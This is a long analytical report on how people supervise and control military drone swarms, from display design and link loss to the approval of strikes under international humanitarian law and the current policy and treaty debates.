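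Twice in each five-minute mission, Wattearachchi and colleagues hid the screen and asked 14 questions, such as where the robots were or how many would soon reach the target. In the second round of missions, people who answered better tended to finish with their robots closer to the target (the correlation between test score and remaining distance was −0.61). The correlation was stronger for perceiving (−0.64) and projecting (−0.60) than for understanding (−0.32). These figures may exaggerate the link, because the researchers focused on the second round partly for its larger number of significant correlations.

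People's ratings of their own awareness did not correlate significantly with performance. These ratings had a correlation of −0.51 with the test scores, which would mean that people who knew more tended to feel less aware. Wattearachchi and colleagues nevertheless describe the two measures as agreeing, so the minus sign may be an error. If it is correct, an operator's confidence is a poor guide to how well they understand the swarm.

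Practice did not always help either. Between the first and second rounds, the median distance from the target fell from 7.8 to 2.5 metres when hazards appeared in scattered places, but rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres when a hazard moved. According to a companion paper, *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025), participants kept more than half of the robots working in nearly 94 per cent of missions. They used only one interface, so it is unclear how much its design contributed to this result.

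### Every robot or a summary

The most direct display has a marker for every robot. *Human collective visualization transparency* (2020) describes one for four groups of 200 simulated agents, each group choosing among up to 16 targets. An agent's marker was yellow while it was undecided and green once it favoured a target. When 60 of the 200 favoured the same target, the group committed to it and its markers turned blue. An operator could in principle anticipate a decision as the green spread, but would have to estimate numbers among 800 markers. It would be easier to read a text count of the agents favouring a target out of the 60 needed, such as "48 of 60".

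Summaries replace the individual markers with something simpler. In the radar search, a heat map could colour each block by how recently a drone had looked at it. The operator would spot a neglected block at once, but wouldn't see why it had been neglected. An outline around each sub-swarm would show where it was and how far it had spread. Alerts would report single events, such as a drone running out of power, but if each of the 60 drones raised one every ten minutes, the operator would receive one every ten seconds on average. Software could combine related alerts into one message, such as "five drones blocked at the north tower".

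There is some evidence that summaries can be as good as full displays. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States*, asked people to predict what a swarm would do next. Predictions were as accurate when people saw only the swarm's average position and an ellipse around it as when they saw every robot. Two displays that showed only a few "leader" robots led to worse predictions. The survey by Kolling and colleagues describes a search task in which operators controlling a swarm did about as well when they received only its centre and average heading as those who received every robot's position. Sending only a summary is useful when bandwidth is scarce, because one short message can replace dozens.

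However, an average can mislead badly once the swarm splits. If 30 drones are at one end of a kilometre-long street and 30 are at the other, their average position is in the middle, where there are no drones. An average battery level of 50 per cent could mean that half the drones have 90 per cent left and the other half have 10. Outlining each group separately and showing how many drones are below a safe battery level would avoid both mistakes.

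Operators also need to be able to command individual robots when something breaks. In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction*, people used augmented reality to have a group of robots move objects. They did better when they specified the result and let the robots divide the work than when they directed robots one at a time. They did best when they could do both, for instance by choosing a working robot to replace one that had failed.

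How much detail a person needs depends on their job. In Northrop Grumman's OFFSET team, commanders and operators worked mainly through the map, while health engineers had to find particular robots quickly, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*. The simulator in *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* listed every ground robot's network address and battery level, which would help someone repairing a robot much more than someone deciding where to search next.

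### CCAST's virtual-reality table

CCAST's headset display showed the model town on a table, and the commander could turn, move and enlarge it with hand controllers. Adams and colleagues explain that a flat map would have suited the mission poorly because it would have hidden the walls of buildings, where many of the markers were, and made it hard to distinguish drones flying at different heights above the same spot.

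Vehicles working on the same task had the same colour, and the commander could select them as a group. A ring around each hostile marker showed how close a vehicle could safely go. When the commander pointed at a vehicle, a symbol appeared showing its type, equipment, battery level and current task, whether it was real or simulated, and whether its reports were up to date. The display also drew the vehicle's planned route.

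A small panel always showed how many aircraft and ground vehicles were available. A list of the tasks under way stayed in view to the commander's left, and a list of hazards and other finds to the right. Sounds alerted the commander to a new hazard or the loss of a vehicle. In the largest exercises there was too much to show at once, so the commander could hide whole classes of object.

The table showed the swarm's state and aims well, and the planned routes gave some idea of what would happen next, but the information could be unreliable. The designers assumed fast, dependable links, yet one commander found that the display lagged behind the vehicles by at least half a minute. A general status panel could reveal communication problems, but the commander apparently had to point at a vehicle to check whether its reports were current. Markers that faded with age, or circles that grew to cover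 everywhere a drone could have reached, would have made old positions obvious.

A drone's movements could also have several explanations. CCAST's drones flew home when they finished a task, ran low on power or were neutralised by a hostile marker. A count of returning drones by reason might have spared the commander much of the checking that raised workload on the visitors' day.

### Why a group is hard to predict

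An operator can know every rule a drone follows and still be surprised by what 60 drones do together. A rule that makes a drone hover when another blocks its way is safe for one drone, but if two meet head-on in an alley, both will hover and the drones behind them will have to queue. Whether a jam forms depends on which drones meet, where and when, and 60 drones make 1,770 possible pairs.

It can be hard to recognise what a swarm is doing. Walker, Lewis and Sycara (2016), in *Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, found that people shown swarms against background noise recognised robots gathering at one point more easily than robots flocking or spreading out. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* reports that people place the centre of a stationary group too far in the direction the group seems to be heading. Software can calculate the centre exactly,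 so operators should not have to judge by eye whether a sub-swarm has crossed a boundary.

People improve with practice. In an experiment from the survey by Kolling and colleagues, participants saw robots scattered among obstacles and had to choose whether spreading out or gathering would cover more ground. Their share of correct choices rose from 60 to 80 per cent over 50 trials. They still got one choice in five wrong, though guessing would have got half wrong.

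Simulation can reveal some surprises before launch, as it did with CCAST's congestion, if the trials include groups as large as those the force plans to use. Trainers could also pause an exercise, hide the display and ask operators where the drones will be in 30 seconds, much as Wattearachchi and colleagues did.

Hussein and colleagues warn that people are less likely to notice a fault in automation that has worked perfectly until then, so training should include failures.

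### Correcting the cause

Knowing why a swarm is doing something is of limited use to an operator who cannot change what it does. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) warns of a "transparency fallacy", in which a dashboard explains a decision but gives people no real way to check or correct it.

The correction also has to address the cause of the error. If image software has mistaken a bus for the radar and the operator only recalls the five drones following it, the next drone to see the bus may follow it too. The operator has to change the label. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a system in which the operator can edit what the image software has recognised, revise the tasks that a language model proposes, or drag a task from one robot to another.

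### When to leave the swarm alone

A correct order can still worsen a swarm's performance if it comes too soon after the last one. A coordinating swarm may do better if the operator waits, because its robots need time to settle after an order, whereas robots that work independently tend to do worse the longer an operator neglects them. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) named this benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence" in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*.

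Suppose three drones are flying side by side and the operator orders them north. Because of direction-sensing errors, drone A heads 30 degrees left of north, B heads due north and C heads 60 degrees right of north. A and C can each sense only B, while B can sense both. Every two seconds, each drone changes its heading to the average of its own and those of the drones it can sense. In the table, negative numbers are degrees left of north and positive numbers are degrees right.

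| Seconds after the order | Drone A | Drone B | Drone C | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −30 | 0 | 60 | 90 |
| 2 | −15 | 10 | 30 | 45 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 8.3 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 14.2 | 11.3 |

The gap halves at each step, and the drones end up flying together about nine degrees off course. If the operator sends a new heading after two seconds, each drone misreads that heading too, and the gap may widen again. An operator who keeps correcting the small error in direction may therefore scatter the group.

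In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people trained for ten minutes, then each steered 40 simulated robots around a 100-by-100-metre field containing 40 targets. The robots averaged their headings every two seconds. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm found few. Participants could order the robots to stop, take a heading, or adjust their spacing, which drew distant neighbours together and pushed close ones apart.

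Each person completed one mission without delay and two in which every message took ten seconds in each direction, so that the effect of an order appeared on screen only after 20 seconds. In one of the delayed missions, the display also predicted where each robot would be by then. These are the averages:

| | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
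| Coverage of target-rich regions (square metres per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity here is zero when the swarm has split and tends to rise as more robots can sense one another. With a delay, people gave fewer orders, the robots had longer to settle after each one, and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as evidence of neglect benevolence.

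But the better-connected swarms found fewer targets, probably because the delay left operators working with old information. The experiment therefore shows that waiting helps cohesion, but not that it helps the mission as a whole. Participants who adjusted the spacing often found similar numbers of targets to those who did so rarely. These figures do not support the claim in the survey by Kolling and colleagues that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse.

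Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that delaying an order can help in a class of systems described by linear equations, and gave a method for calculating the best time to give it. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, then tested people on a task where waiting could help. While a swarm was moving into one formation, the operator had to choose when to redirect it so that it reached a second formation as soon as possible. People learned to come close to the best time, and displays showing the robots' progress towards agreement could help them.

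In the radar search, software could show when a sub-swarm's headings had settled, or advise the operator to wait another four seconds before turning it. It should not hold back an order that keeps drones away from the sheltering families, because avoiding harm to them matters far more than keeping the sub-swarm together.

### Delayed and partial information

The predictive display recovered about two-thirds of the targets lost to the delay and about half of the lost coverage. It assumed that each robot would keep its heading and speed. That was reasonable in an open field at half a metre a second, since a robot moved only 10 metres in 20 seconds. A drone at 10 metres a second would cover 200 metres in that time and might turn several corners. A display for a city would have to use the drones' planned routes, and it still could not predict when a drone would find its street blocked.

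When the link can carry only some of the drones' messages, the drones should send the most useful ones first. One report that a sub-swarm has finished its block may be more useful than 20 position updates, and a warning that a drone is about to cross a boundary should go ahead of both.

Sometimes a link works in only one direction, so the drones may receive orders while the operator sees no reports, or the reverse. An operator who sees no reports can still send an order that is safe wherever the drones are, such as to climb above the rooftops and wait, but should avoid one that depends on their exact positions. The display therefore has to distinguish a drone that has not reported from one that has not confirmed an order.

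### When the link is lost

A drone that loses contact altogether needs an instruction that it already carries. Planners have several options.

| Response | What a drone in the radar search does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return home | Leaves its block and flies to the launch zone | A brief interruption can end its search |
| Hold position | Hovers until the link comes back | It uses up its battery and may be a target |
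| Finish the current task | Completes its survey, then flies home | Some tasks, such as following the radar, have no natural end |
| Continue under the last order | Goes on to search other blocks until its battery runs low | The operator may have changed the order since |

Returning home is often the safest choice for a single drone that loses its link. But a drone like CCAST's could lose its link whenever it went behind a building, and it might never finish a survey if it flew home every time. Jamming could also send all 60 drones back at once. If one drone could land safely every five seconds, the last would have to wait about five minutes, and some might not have enough charge left. An enemy who noticed the pattern could end the search with a short burst of jamming, or follow the drones to the launch zone.

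Holding position suits short interruptions, provided the drone leaves while it still has enough battery to fly home. A drone with six minutes of battery left that needs two minutes to fly home and one minute in reserve can wait for three minutes. Ground robots can wait much longer, and CCAST's stayed where they were after finishing a task.

Finishing the current task wastes less work and is fairly easy to predict. If a drone disappears behind a building halfway through a four-minute survey, the operator can expect to hear from it in about two minutes. Continuing under the last order gets more done during a long interruption, but it relies most heavily on old information. Suppose the operator learns that families are sheltering in block nine and forbids low flight there. A drone out of contact in block eight will not receive the limit and may go on to search block nine at five metres above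 the ground.

The best response therefore depends on the task. A searching drone could finish its survey, climb above the rooftops to look for a signal, wait for a minute and then go home. A drone following the radar could keep following until it reached the edge of the search area or its battery reserve, since the swarm might not find the radar again. All of them should keep to the limits they already have. (Whether permission to strike survives a lost link is a separate question.)

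The rest of the swarm also needs a rule for missing drones. If it reassigns a drone's streets as soon as contact drops, two drones may search the same place, but if it waits too long, the radar may escape through the unsearched streets. The operator's display could count down to when each missing drone should reappear, and the software could reassign that drone's streets if it doesn't reappear by then.

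### Displays and autonomy that adapt

Too much information can overload operators and too little work can bore them, so software could adjust both during the mission. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (Hussein and Abbass, 2018) classifies systems that make such changes by who controls them. The operator decides how much to leave to the machines in an adaptable system, while the software decides in an adaptive one. A mixed-initiative system combines the two, for example by letting the operator choose in normal conditions and the software act when time is very short.

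An adaptive system for the 60 drones might measure the operator's workload and, above a certain level, replace individual battery warnings with a single count, or swap drones that are low on battery for charged ones without the operator's approval. When the workload fell, it would restore the individual warnings and the approval requests. To avoid constant switching, it could simplify the display at a workload score of 60 and restore the details only below 50.

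Some evidence suggests that this can work. Adams and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that used the workload software they later took to Fort Campbell. People supervised a simulated aircraft while also monitoring systems, managing resources and handling communications. Overall performance improved when the system adjusted its autonomy to their estimated workload. But they supervised only one aircraft, so the result may not hold for a swarm. In a swarm study that Kolling and colleagues summarise, operators could let the robots spread out by themselves or direct selected groups, and they did best when they used both methods. This supports flexible control, but the operators chose when to switch, so it does not show that software should make that decision.

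An operator who is already overloaded may have no time to work out what to delegate. If the software decides instead, authority over the swarm can shift without the operator asking for it. Hussein and colleagues add that a badly timed change can be inappropriate or annoying, and that the right workload threshold varies with the person and the task. In one study they describe, raising the threshold increased both workload and situation awareness on some tasks, but only workload on others. Engineers therefore can't build in a single setting that suits every case.

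A more serious problem may be that heart rate does not show why an operator is overloaded, which software would have to know to choose the right change. At Fort Campbell, CCAST's commanders were sometimes overloaded because they could not tell what had happened to individual drones. A system that responded to high workload by hiding those drones would have removed the information they were looking for.

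Handing work back to the operator can also cause problems. If the software replaces eight drones during a busy period and then returns that job to the operator, some of the replacements may lack the cameras or limits the originals had. The software should keep a short list of its changes and show it to the operator when the workload drops, before it resumes prompting the operator for input.

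## Approving the use of force

In the plan for the radar search, two drones attack the radar after a person approves. The meaning of that approval depends on what the person can see at the time and how much the drones still have to decide afterwards.

### Four kinds of permission

| Arrangement | Example from the radar search | What the person knows when deciding | What the swarm decides later |
|---|---|---|---|
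| Approval of each strike | The operator sees the radar parked by a warehouse and approves an attack on it | What the target is, where it is and what was around it a few seconds ago | Which drone attacks, its route and the moment of impact |
| Approval of a batch | The operator marks the radar and its two support lorries and approves all three attacks at once | The same for each vehicle, though some pictures may be older than others | Which drone takes which vehicle, and in what order |
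| Chance to veto | The swarm announces that it will attack the radar in 30 seconds unless the operator stops it | Whatever the operator manages to check in 30 seconds, possibly nothing | Which targets to propose, and when to start the countdown |
| Advance permission | Before launch, the commander permits up to two attacks on one model of radar, within the twelve blocks, until 14:30 | Reports about the area and test results for the recognition software, but no particular target | Whether a vehicle is that model of radar, and where and when to attack it |

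Approval of a batch, such as "these six lorries", can easily turn into advance permission to attack "lorries of this type", which leaves the choice of lorry to the machines. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair of a UN expert group on autonomous weapons made this distinction in September 2026. The chair contrasted a group of targets that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a formation they have identified, with a class from which the system picks its own targets. Suppose the operator approves an attack on a convoy of six lorries and a seventh joins it. If the software stored the order as "the convoy", the drones may attack the seventh lorry, which nobody approved. The software should store the six lorries as separate targets.

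When an operator is overloaded, attacks that need approval are delayed, while attacks that go ahead unless vetoed may not be checked at all. Suppose six requests arrive together and each takes ten seconds to check. If every attack needs approval, the sixth waits a minute for a decision, and the target may escape. If attacks go ahead unless the operator vetoes them within 30 seconds, the operator has time to check only three, and the other three proceed unchecked.

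### A minibus arrives after approval

Suppose the operator approves an attack on the radar when the armed drone is 400 metres away. At 10 metres a second, the drone takes 40 seconds to arrive. In that time, a minibus moving at the same speed could reach the radar from 400 metres away, where it would have been outside the picture when the operator approved the attack. The approval may have been right at the time, but somebody has to check the area again before impact.

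An operator who keeps watching can call off the attack, but only until a few seconds before impact. If the picture takes two seconds to arrive, the operator three seconds to react and the order two seconds to reach the drone, the minibus has to come into view at least seven seconds before impact, when it would still be 70 metres from the radar. The picture therefore has to show at least 70 metres of every road leading to the radar, which a close-up of the target would not do.

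An operator who approves a batch of three simultaneous attacks has to watch three scenes at once. Spacing the attacks 40 seconds apart would let the operator watch one scene at a time, but the first explosion would warn the drivers of the other two vehicles. An operator with a veto needs to be able to stop an attack at any point until impact. If the operator can no longer stop it once the drone begins its approach, the veto can't protect, for example, a minibus that arrives later.

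When operators approve an attack in advance, perhaps nobody is watching when it happens. Engineers could program the drones not to attack when another vehicle is within 50 metres, which would protect a passing minibus if the software detected it. But a fixed distance cannot account for how many people are inside, or whether waiting another ten seconds would let them pass.

The software may also mistake the minibus for the radar. Suppose the drones inspect 2,000 other vehicles, and the software has a one-in-1,000 chance of misidentifying each as the radar. Even this low error rate would produce two false matches on average, and an 86 per cent chance of at least one if the mistakes are independent. Both permitted attacks could hit civilian vehicles before any drone found the radar.

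### When the link fails before the attack

If a drone approved to strike a radar loses contact with its operator 30 seconds before impact, it can break off or continue. Breaking off protects a minibus near the radar, but lets the enemy save the radar by jamming the drone's communications. Continuing makes the attack harder for the enemy to stop, but also harder for the operator to call off.

One compromise is an approval that expires. It might cover one vehicle at one position for 45 seconds, and lapse sooner if the vehicle moves more than 20 metres. The drone could then finish an attack that was nearly complete, but could not chase the radar across the city. The minibus would still be at risk during those 45 seconds, so the operator should know before approving whether the drone will continue if it loses its link.

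Letting a drone attack unless the operator vetoes it is dangerous on a poor link, because silence may mean either that the operator has no objection or that the operator is unreachable. The drone should attack only if the operator's station has confirmed that it received the warning and the link is still working. That confirmation proves only that the warning appeared on a screen, not that the operator saw it.

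Advance permission is the form of approval least affected by a lost link, which is a large part of why it appeals to militaries. But a commander cannot withdraw permission from a drone that is out of contact. If a caller reports at 14:10 that families are sheltering near the radar, a disconnected drone may still attack the radar at 14:25.

Limits on the number of attacks can fail too. Suppose a commander permits a group of ten armed drones to make two attacks in total. If the drones lose contact with one another, each may have no record of an attack, and all ten could strike. The commander can prevent this by giving the permission to only two drones.

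### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead the person approving force to accept a system's bad recommendation, even when they have enough time, a clear view of the situation and a working communications link. It can also lead people to miss a problem because the system raised no alarm.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both kinds of error in an experiment with a simulated flight task. Participants with a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid did worse at monitoring than participants without one. They missed events that the aid did not point out, and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

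In a more recent experiment with a military theme, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from a person or from AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI could make operators trust it more without making them better at finding its mistakes. But the experiment compared members of the public with different backgrounds, so it did not test how training affects soldiers.

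Neither experiment involved a person approving attacks by a swarm, and the bias could be stronger or weaker in that setting. The stakes might make people more careful, but a swarm can send many similar requests, and several drones can appear to confirm each other. If five drones run the same recognition software, they may all mistake a lorry with a dish on its roof for a radar, so their reports are not independent.

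An operator who approves nearly all of the machines' attack requests may still be judging badly. Suppose 95 of every 100 requests are sound. Someone who approves all 100 without looking will be right 95 per cent of the time. A careful operator who refuses four of the five bad requests and approves all the good ones will be right 99 per cent of the time. The scores are close, but the first person approves five wrongful attacks and the second approves one.

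An approval step adds human judgement only if the person can find out that a request is wrong and is free to refuse it. An approver whose screen shows only a tight crop of the target, labelled "radar", cannot find out whether the label is wrong. A commander who asks approvers to explain every refusal but no approvals discourages them from refusing. Approvers also need some evidence independent of the software's conclusion, such as a view of the wider street, older pictures or a report from someone on the ground. The force could use planted errors to test approvers as well as read-backs, provided it also counts how many good requests the approvers wrongly refuse.

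### What the law asks of the attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets the same basic rules for a swarm as for any other weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes that law, explains the rules in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). The ICRC considers a weapon autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. A weapon that only locks on to a target a person has already chosen does not meet this definition. Auterion's five drones in Maryland probably would not meet it either, but the ordinary rules would still apply to them.

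**Distinction** requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. A military radar is a military objective by nature, because it always serves a military purpose. A minibus may become one while it carries soldiers to the front, but it becomes a civilian object again when that use ends. If an operator approves attacks on "minibuses carrying troops" in advance, a minibus may therefore stop being a lawful target between the weapon's activation and impact. The ICRC wants states to limit autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature. It argues that a weapon that recognises an enemy submarine's signature is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, while one that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers may attack civilians fleeing in similar trucks.

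Judging whether a person may be attacked is even harder, because a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is protected, and that status can change within seconds. To a sensor, someone putting down a rifle may look much like someone about to raise it. The ICRC warns that a swarm used against people could repeatedly strike soldiers who were out of the fight, which might amount to the forbidden practice of leaving no survivors.

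**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The minibus raises the expected harm, but the advantage can also change. Suppose the commander wants to destroy the radar before an air raid at 14:20, and headquarters cancels the raid at 14:00. Destroying the radar now brings less advantage, so harm that the commander might have accepted at 13:50 could be excessive at 14:10. A permission that runs until 14:30 stays in force despite this change unless someone withdraws it.

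A commander approving a batch of strikes must decide whether to weigh them separately or together. Destroying one of four radars may achieve little if the other three cover the same sky. The ICRC accepts that a commander can judge the value of each strike as part of a coordinated attack on an air-defence system, provided the whole attack is a finite event with defined limits. The commander therefore cannot base that judgement on every radar the swarm might find that week.

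**Precautions in attack** require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the rules. Instructions given beforehand are not enough on their own, and in the ICRC's view, neither is a technical feature such as a self-deactivation timer. If a weapon attacks too fast for a person to intervene, the rules may require the force to use a slower one that allows intervention, where feasible. Feasibility depends on military as well as humanitarian considerations, so a commander could argue that a slower weapon would have let a target such as a radar escape.

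Lawyers disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because no person has to act after that. On this view, the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time before it switches off, would be lawful. For the radar search, that means every street in twelve blocks until 14:30. A commander could hardly judge this with families moving around the city, but might be able to for one fenced military compound over ten minutes.

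The ICRC also sees a special problem in complex swarms, because engineers can predict their emergent behaviour only as a range of probabilities. It doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of such a weapon, and concludes that complex swarms that use machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful in any use. This seems too broad if it covers every swarm that behaves unpredictably. If the drones can attack only the vehicle that the operator has marked, an unpredictable search route does not change the target. The argument is much stronger against a swarm whose drones also choose targets among themselves.

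### Who authorised the strikes in recent trials

In *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, Amir (September 2026) reported that a Swedish drone had successfully bombed a target it picked itself, using a map drawn by a person. A person may still have authorised the strike. If the map marked an area where the drone could attack anything that matched a description, whoever set those terms gave permission in advance. If a person reviewed the drone's choice and then released the bomb, that person approved a single strike. If the map only helped the drone navigate, it was not a form of permission. The trial involved only one drone, so it is weak evidence about how people authorise attacks by a swarm.

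The US Army's test in Germany two months later combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missile systems, according to Singsit (2026), in *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*. "Coordinated" describes how the drones worked together, and it would apply whether a commander approved the strikes one by one, approved them all at once or let the drones attack whatever they recognised on the range.

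In any live-fire test, officials clear civilians from the range and authorise firing before the drones take off. Their permission matters for safety, but it shows little about control in combat, where a commander would have to consider whether civilians might arrive.

Other recent accounts fit the four arrangements more clearly, though they come from companies or second-hand reports. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026) reports that British companies flew eight quadcopters in Wales that found targets by themselves, and that a person gave approval to strike. One approval could have covered several targets. Prus's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* (2026), based on the company's announcement, reports that one operator in Florida used three drones to destroy three targets at the same time in January 2026. The operator seems to have approved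 the targets as a batch, since one person could hardly have examined all three separately at the moment of impact.

The clearest example of advance permission comes from Ukraine. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a *New Scientist* report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a battlefield test from about two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front line near Bakhmut and killed two Russian soldiers. Their instructions were to destroy everything they encountered, which is the broadest possible target type. On the ICRC's reading of the law, whoever activated the drones would have needed to be sure that they could not encounter civilians or wounded or surrendering soldiers, which would be very hard to establish near a front line.

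### US policy

The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a person to approve each strike. The Congressional Research Service explains that the phrase means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control. Carefully limited permission given in advance could satisfy that standard. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field, although the Defense Department can waive this review in urgent cases.

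The directive distinguishes autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones, which attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator approves each strike or a true batch, and autonomous if the operator gives advance permission to attack a class of targets. The original 2012 directive also required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that, if they lost contact, they would not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. Under that rule, a disconnected drone could finish its attack on an approved radar but could not choose a second one.

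The June 2026 memorandum gave the department 90 days to produce a new version of the directive, so the 2023 wording may already be out of date. A change to the rules on review and lost links would matter more to an operator than a change to the word "appropriate", because those rules determine what engineers build into the drones.

### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A United Nations transcript shows that their expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, although Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations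 growing* (2026).

Drafts show what that control might involve. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier version, listed limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks, along with a way to deactivate the weapon in time. It also included a call for states to reduce automation bias as far as possible, but did not specify how. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch urged states to keep a provision from the draft report of July 2026 under which only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission parameters.

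Under that provision, the drones in a swarm could still hold an auction to decide which of them attacked the approved radar, because the target would stay the same, but they could not agree to attack a missile launcher instead. A drone might also widen its search area because a neighbour has crashed. If the permission to attack applies wherever a drone is searching, the swarm has then also enlarged the area in which it may use force.

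States interpret the references to human control differently. Turkey told the expert group's closing session that they did not create new legal standards or require constant, direct control in every phase, according to the United Nations transcript. The chair said that the group's description of an autonomous weapon depended on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. A swarm that can choose and attack targets would therefore seem to count as autonomous even if its operators approve every strike.

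In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for a treaty but regretted two omissions. The draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and states had removed a rule limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Together, the two rules would prohibit advance permission to attack soldiers or requisitioned minibuses but could still allow it for radars. The ICRC would also bar autonomous weapons from places where civilians are present, which would rule out any advance permission in the twelve blocks. Elsewhere, the ICRC (2026) stresses that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

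On 21 November 2026, the treaty's member states agreed to develop new rules on autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and the agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). All 128 parties have to agree, so a large majority may not be enough. Some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to negotiate outside this framework. That would avoid the veto, but the main producers of these weapons might not join the resulting treaty.

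Three days later, the ICRC's president told the UN Security Council that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (ICRC, 2026). For now, the agreement places no new limits on swarms, and the existing rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions still apply.

### Responsibility when several people share the work

Suppose a strike on the radar kills people in the minibus. The approver saw an empty street. The goals controller had heard that families were leaving by that road but had not passed it on. The health controller knew the attacking drone's camera was failing, and the commander had chosen the rule that made drones continue without a link. Each had part of the information or authority needed to prevent the deaths.

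The ICRC says the law requires the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to determine whether it is lawful, and that they remain accountable for that judgement. In its 2025 draft, the expert group also asked states to ensure individual accountability through a responsible chain of human command. The commander who set the lost-link rule could therefore share responsibility with whoever pressed the button, even if the commander never saw the radar.

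But a person can be responsible for a mistake without being guilty of a crime. A criminal court usually has to establish what a person knew and intended, and four people with partial knowledge may each lack the guilty state of mind. The state can still be responsible for what its forces did. Campaigners think this makes accountability too easy to evade. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability can be meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. An approver who had three seconds and a cropped picture would be easy to identify after a strike, but blaming that person would do little to explain why it happened.

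A crew can reduce the problem by giving one named person the authority to approve an attack and letting any controller stop it. The drones should obey a stop even if an approval sent earlier reaches them afterward. Under this rule, the health controller could prevent the strike without first persuading the approver that the camera was failing. However, one nervous or mistaken controller could also stop the strike and leave the enemy's radar intact.

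The software should also record the picture the approver saw, how old it was, how long it was on screen, and which warnings other controllers had sent. A record with only a name and the word "approved" would show who had the authority but not whether that person had any chance to make a good decision.

### Speed or approval

The military argument for advance permission is that some targets can leave before an attack is approved and carried out. Suppose a drone detects a radar, its report takes 10 seconds to reach an approver, the approver needs 45 seconds, and an armed drone then takes 40 seconds to fly to the target. The attack comes 95 seconds after detection. With advance permission, it could come after 40 seconds. If the radar's crew can pack up and leave in a minute, they would escape while the attack was waiting for approval or on its way.

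But much of this delay comes from waiting for approval before sending the armed drone. The drone could instead set off as soon as another drone detects the radar, and wait nearby for a decision. It would arrive after 40 seconds and receive the decision after 55, so approval would add 15 seconds instead of 55. This would not work if the drone's approach alerted the crew, but it shows that a force should look for other ways to save time before it gives up approval.

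Speed is a much better argument for advance permission in missile defence, because missiles may arrive before anyone can study a picture. Armed forces have used automatic missile defences for years, usually with a human supervisor who can intervene. The ICRC notes that most autonomous weapons in use today operate where civilians are absent or where the force has taken steps to keep them out. Success in those conditions is not evidence for advance permission in a city.

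Supporters of advance permission also cite the size of swarms. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli argue that direct control of each robot in a swarm is impossible and counterproductive, so human involvement has to shift to the swarm as a whole. That is true of flying and searching, but the work of approving strikes depends on the number of attacks, not the number of drones. The radar search uses 60 drones and needs perhaps one or two approvals. In a mass attack on air defences with 50 targets, the number of approvals would be a real obstacle, and commanders would have to choose between adding approvers, approving strikes in batches and giving permission in advance.

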